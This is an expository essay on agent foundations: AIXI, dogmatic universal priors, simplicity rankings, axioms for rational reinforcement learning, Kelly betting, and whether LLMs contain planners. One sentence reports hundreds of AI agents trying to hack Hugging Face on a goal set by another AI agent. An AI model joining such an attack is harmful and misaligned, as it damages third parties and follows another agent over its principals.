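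The most damaging reply is that enough shallow circuits, suitably combined, can carry out almost any program. A computer running a chess engine consists of simple logic gates, but the engine still searches through possible moves. Whether an LLM contains a planner therefore depends on how its circuits work together, especially when it writes out a long chain of reasoning. The author concedes that such chains allow much more sequential computation, but hasn't worked out how this affects the argument.

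The observation behind the post, that AI agents lack sustained pursuit of a goal, has also weakened. In July 2026, four months after the post appeared, hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal that another AI agent had given them, according to Levine. The incident doesn't show whether a planner or a collection of heuristics produced their behavior.

One commenter suggested that how a program is produced may matter as much as its length and performance. Training adjusts a network to do slightly better on each example, which may favour circuits for particular tasks. Evolution tests an animal over a whole lifetime, which may favour general abilities. Another commenter objected that evolution mostly produces narrow intelligence and that humans are an exception. If the first commenter is right, a theorem about all short programs that perform well could be true and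 still be of little help in understanding the programs that training finds.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a separate claim about behaviour: an LLM succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. Changing the rules of chess slightly would test this. A program that plans using a model of the rules should adapt once it knows the change, while a program that relies on remembered positions should play much worse. But a collection of heuristics that failed this test wouldn't refute the conjecture, which concerns programs close in length to an ideal agent. Nobody knows that length, and a program with a trillion parameters may be far longer.

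## Can either argument supply what the other leaves open?

A program built as a Bayesian agent still needs a prior and a goal. Savage's axioms allow an agent to be nearly certain that it will rain for ever, and a code for weather data contains no goal. One might hope to combine the two arguments, taking the prior from description length and the goal from decision theory. Other researchers have looked for consistency conditions that lead to likelihoods, penalties for complexity or a model of the world. In one kind of repeated betting, minimising code length is equivalent to maximising money.

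### An agent with Solomonoff's prior

Hutter's AIXI, the best-known combination, acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know its environment, so it considers every environment a computer could simulate, and gives environment ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. It then follows the policy π with the highest

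Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the average reward the policy can expect in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less. As observations arrive, AIXI conditions its weights on them. Whoever sets the task supplies the rewards.

The prior still depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer increases a forecaster's total log loss by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no similar bound on how much the change can harm an agent's performance.

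Suppose an agent takes the bus to work every day and receives a reward of 0.4, while the train would give it 0.9. We can construct an environment called "hell" that behaves as an ordinary universal prior predicts as long as the agent takes the bus, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. We then define a new prior that gives hell a weight of 15/16 and the ordinary prior 1/16. The new prior is still universal, since every computable environment keeps some weight, and it corresponds to a computer on which ordinary programs are 4 bits longer.

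If the agent expects the bus to keep giving 0.4, staying on the bus is worth 0.4. Switching to the train is worth at most 1/16, even if the train gives the highest possible reward outside hell, so the agent takes the bus. Since hell and the ordinary prior make the same predictions about bus journeys, the day's observations leave the weights at 15/16 and 1/16, and the agent refuses the train again the next day. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. They prove that for any computable policy and any threshold above zero, there is a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow the policy for as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary prior stays above the threshold.

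On a record of bus journeys of any length, the 4 extra bits raise the commuter's log loss by at most 4 bits over what it would be with the ordinary prior, and AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own policy. But the commuter loses 0.5 in reward every day, indefinitely, by not taking the train. The computer that expected rain after ten dry days received the evidence against its forecast on the eleventh day, whatever it had predicted, whereas the commuter will receive the evidence against hell only if it takes the train.

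The commuter is still coherent. It updates by conditioning and maximises expected utility, and its policy isn't dominated. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is dominated in the class of all computable environments, so requiring an agent to avoid dominated policies rules out nothing here. If two policies first differ after some history, then for either policy there is a computable environment that produces this history and then always rewards that policy and never the other.

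Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a computer is an unnatural choice, but find it hard to say what a natural one would be. We could require that the chosen computer and a standard one can each imitate the other with a short program. But this wouldn't exclude the dogmatic computer, which needs only 4 bits to imitate the ordinary one and can itself be imitated with a short program if its policy is as simple as "take the bus". We would also still have to choose the standard computer. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting computers according to how easily they imitate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

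The difficulty doesn't depend on a single peculiar environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives another construction, in which every environment has a twin that carries much more weight and differs only in punishing departures from the policy. Leike and Hutter describe some exceptions. AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choices. A Bayesian agent also learns to act well if it looks further and further ahead and can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

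Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were there. The commuter would draw an environment other than hell about one time in sixteen, so it would eventually try the train. But if hell were real, exploring this way would ruin the commuter. It would also be a mistake by the commuter's own prior, because the policy with the highest expected utility already explores as much as that prior makes worthwhile. Leike and Hutter raise a similar worry about Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp. It approaches the best achievable value on average, whichever computer is used, but to do so it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

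### Consistent rankings of theories

If description length can't choose a prior for an agent, perhaps consistency conditions can at least justify preferring simple theories. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, consider someone who ranks theories by plausibility after seeing a record that shows only how often each kind of observation occurred. They impose five conditions on how the rankings for different records fit together.

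| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Order | For every record, the ranking is complete and transitive. |
| Recombination | If we split a record in two and both parts make theory a at least as plausible as b, no other split makes b at least as plausible in both parts and strictly more plausible in one. |
| Archimedean | If adding some data to a record moves a from below b to above it, enough copies of those data will put a above b whatever the starting record. |
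| Diversity | For any four theories, more data could rank them in any strict order. |
| Solvability | For any three theories, more data could make them equally plausible. |

Rankings that satisfy all five order the theories by a score,

w(a) + Σ n(x) · v(a, x),

where n(x) is the number of times observation x occurred. We can read v(a, x) as the logarithm of the probability that theory a gives to x, and w(a) as a fixed bonus for simplicity. The score is then minus the length of a two-part code. If w(a) is instead the logarithm of a prior probability, the same score ranks theories by their probability given the data.

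Recombination allows the fixed bonus for simplicity. Suppose the theory that it rains on 30 per cent of days takes 3 more bits to state than the fair-coin theory. On a 20-day record with 6 rainy days, the 30 per cent theory needs 20.6 bits in total and the fair-coin theory needs 20, so the fair-coin theory ranks higher. On two such records together, the 30 per cent theory ranks higher, with 38.3 bits against 40, because it is stated only once. A condition that a theory that wins on each of two records must also win on both together would therefore exclude any preference for simplicity. Recombination instead compares two ways of splitting one record in half, so the 3 bits count twice in each and cancel.

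The condition can fail when observations together carry information that they don't carry separately. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's example, a common disease causes either of two symptoms but rarely both, and a rare disease causes both. A patient who shows the first symptom twice probably has the common disease, and so does one who shows the second symptom twice. If we regroup the same four observations into two records that each contain both symptoms, both records point to the rare disease. Many of Solomonoff's programs also describe patterns, such as alternating rain and dry weather, that a count of rainy days would not capture.

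Gilboa and Schmeidler defend only the first three conditions as principles of reasoning. Diversity and solvability are technical conditions. Our weather diary fails diversity if the theories are all the possible rates of rain, because rates of 0.1 and 0.9 can't both fit a record better than a rate of 0.5 does. The score can still be reasonable in such cases, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is the only one.

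The conditions also don't determine what w measures. It could be program length, or a prejudice in favour of a theory one's teacher invented. Gilboa and Schmeidler doubt that program length is the right measure, because it gives as much weight to the digits of an arbitrary number as to steps of reasoning. The law y = 1.30972x takes many more bits than y = 2x, but few social scientists would call it a more complicated theory.

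The rankings don't even determine the strength of the preference. Doubling every v and every w leaves all the rankings unchanged but turns prior odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the coin into 64 to 1. If we already know what probability each theory gives to the data, we can remove this freedom by requiring v to match, but that is a further assumption. A Bayesian agent also needs probabilities for sets of theories so that it can average their forecasts, but these rankings compare only single theories.

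### A world-model from given rewards

In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) start with rewards and derive the probabilities. Their agent considers contracts, which specify a reward, possibly negative, for every possible event. They assume that the agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both, and that a contract is acceptable exactly when the same contract with the signs of its rewards reversed is rejectable. Any sum or positive multiple of acceptable contracts must also be acceptable. A contract is acceptable if the agent can't lose by it, and not acceptable if the agent is certain to lose.

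If the weather can only be rainy or dry, each contract is a point on a graph. The axioms imply that a straight line through the origin separates the contracts the agent accepts from those it rejects. If the line passes through the contract that loses 7 in rain and gains 3 in dry weather, the probability of rain is 0.3, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. The agent would accept the contract if the loss were 6 and reject it if the loss were 8. The same probabilities must explain its decisions about every contract, whereas Wald's theorem allows a different prior for each decision problem.

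An agent with only one task may not need these probabilities. Someone choosing between two equally good, equally priced pizza companies only has to know which is more likely to deliver on time. Sunehag and Hutter get numerical probabilities because their agent must have an opinion about every possible set of rewards. They extend the result to actions by having the agent choose between environments as well as contracts, which gives it a separate set of probabilities for the results of each action.

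The axioms require the agent to accept the sum of any two acceptable contracts. Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, which made trouble for them in the case of the person who needed $2 for the bus. The rewards therefore have to be utilities already. Conditioning is added as a definition rather than derived from the axioms. After an observation, the agent is supposed to judge a contract as it would earlier have judged a version that pays nothing unless that observation occurs. But an agent could accept this beforehand and still change its mind in some other way, as Hacking pointed out about conditional bets.

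With infinitely many possible events, the agent may not have ordinary probabilities. It could judge a sequence of rewards by its long-run average, which ignores any finite number of them. Each single event would then have probability zero. Sunehag and Hutter rule this out by requiring the agent's decision about a contract to match its decision about shortened versions of the contract, once those versions include enough of the events.

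AIXI satisfies their axioms, but so does an agent that uses almost any other weights instead of Solomonoff's, including the dogmatic commuter's. They also prove that if some sequence of policies can eventually perform as well as possible in every environment in a class, measured by the share of the best achievable reward, then an agent that gives some weight to each of those environments will do so too. Leike and Hutter note that no such policies exist for the class of all computable environments, which is why the commuter can stay on the bus.

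### Money measured in bits

Gambling provides a case in which the goal and the code fit together without anyone having to choose the codewords to suit the goal. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, describes a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on rain and dry weather every day, although the chance of dry weather is really 0.7. The gambler puts a share b of their money on dry weather and the rest on rain. Their money is multiplied by 2b on a dry day and by 2(1 − b) on a rainy day, so in the long run the number of times it doubles per day is

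0.7 log₂(2b) + 0.3 log₂(2(1 − b)).

The growth rate equals 1 minus the cross-entropy, where b is the probability the code assigns to dry weather. A gambler who bets by the true probability of 0.7 gets the highest growth rate, 0.119 bits a day. One who believes the probability is 0.6, and bets accordingly, gets 0.088. The gap of 0.031 bits is the KL divergence. Over 100 days with 70 dry ones, £1 becomes about £3,700 for the first gambler and £430 for the second.

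The match holds for individual records as well as on average. After n days, the gambler's original £1 becomes 2ⁿ · q(x) pounds, where q(x) is the probability their bets imply for the observed weather. Each bit saved in coding the diary therefore doubles the gambler's money.

We can use this to build a Bayes mixture out of cash. The gambler puts £1 into each of eleven funds, which bet according to the rates 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and never moves money between them. At every point, each fund's share of the total equals the probability its rate would have after conditioning on the outcomes so far. The total is never less than the money in the best fund, which is the earlier bound on regret expressed in pounds.

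Information has a fixed value here too. Looking at the sky each morning provides an average of 0.103 bits of information about rain and raises the growth rate from 0.119 to 0.221 bits a day. For the umbrella agent, the value of the same observation depended on whether it had a working umbrella.

The fixed price of each bit of error depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest what he wins. He should bet the whole dollar on dry weather, which gains 40 cents on average, compared with 16 cents if he divides it 70–30. He would make the same bet if he thought the chance of dry weather was 0.6, so the 0.031 bits of error would cost him nothing.

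Kelly said that his rule had "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". It uses the logarithm because reinvested gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. A gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who always divides their money in some other fixed way.

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 article, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) grants that someone who bets this way will almost certainly beat him in the long run, but he still prefers to bet according to his own taste for risk. *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), also a reprint, shows that for any utility that is a power of wealth, Kelly's rule doesn't maximise expected utility, however many rounds are played. The table shows the best bets for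 four gamblers who all know that the chance of dry weather is 0.7.

| Utility of wealth W | Share on dry weather | Growth in bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.000 | None; certain to go broke eventually |
| √W | 0.845 | 0.023 |
| log W | 0.700 | 0.119 |
| −1/W | 0.604 | 0.090 |

The gambler with utility W risks ruin every day for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. The gambler with utility −1/W worries more about losses than Kelly's gambler and bets almost exactly like someone who has logarithmic utility and thinks the chance is 0.6. An observer who knows only the bets can't tell these last two apart, just as choices between umbrellas couldn't separate probabilities from utilities that vary with the weather.

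*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) proves that this resemblance is general. Over a long horizon, an investor with a power utility chooses the portfolio that Kelly would recommend for a distorted set of frequencies. For the −1/W gambler, periods with about 60 per cent dry days dominate the average utility. Over 1,000 days the chance of so few dry days is less than one in a billion, but the losses reduce utility enough to outweigh their rarity. The distortion disappears only with logarithmic utility, in which case the gambler bets by the true probability. Kelly's rule therefore requires either logarithmic utility or a gambler who reinvests and wants to be almost certain of finishing ahead.

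### Which foundation is firmer?

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth claims that interpretations of probability based on information theory are "much more solid" than those based on coherence theorems. He adds that they cover only probability, not goals.

The claim has some force, because neither the Kraft inequality nor the bound on a mixture's regret requires an agent that ranks millions of imaginary acts or values a package of bets at the sum of the bets' separate values. Someone who doubts the independence axiom can therefore still accept both results.

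But matching a code to the source assumes a particular loss, the average number of bits. Suppose instead that the reader has to find each record by trying every string of the right length, so that each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try. The diarist should then minimise the average of 2 to the power of the code length. The gambler with utility −1/W faces the same problem, since that gambler's wealth halves with each extra bit. If 70 per cent of days are dry, the best code is the one built for 60.4 per cent, so the code no longer shows the true probability, even though the diarist knows it.

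For someone who pays for storage, counting the average number of bits is a modest assumption, because each bit takes up the same space. Wentworth seems to be right that this is easier to accept than preferences over every lottery. The advantage is smaller for an agent that has to act. Kelly warned that the value of a communication system generally depends on things outside it. He thought that comparing systems requires a cost function whose average is meaningful, and he cited von Neumann's utility theory as one way to get it. Some engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise the rate of information, which he considered unjustified without further analysis. The commuter on the bus had a similar problem, since a guarantee about its log loss did not improve its rewards.

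Wentworth hopes that someone will find coherence theorems based purely on information theory, and suggests that they might replace money with negentropy, which measures how far a physical system is from complete disorder. Kelly's gambler is an encouraging precedent because he turns bits of information directly into money, but this depends on reinvesting his winnings. For the man who bets one dollar a week on the same weather, an extra bit can be worth nothing. The same argument would apply to a physical resource only if that resource compounded as reinvested money does.
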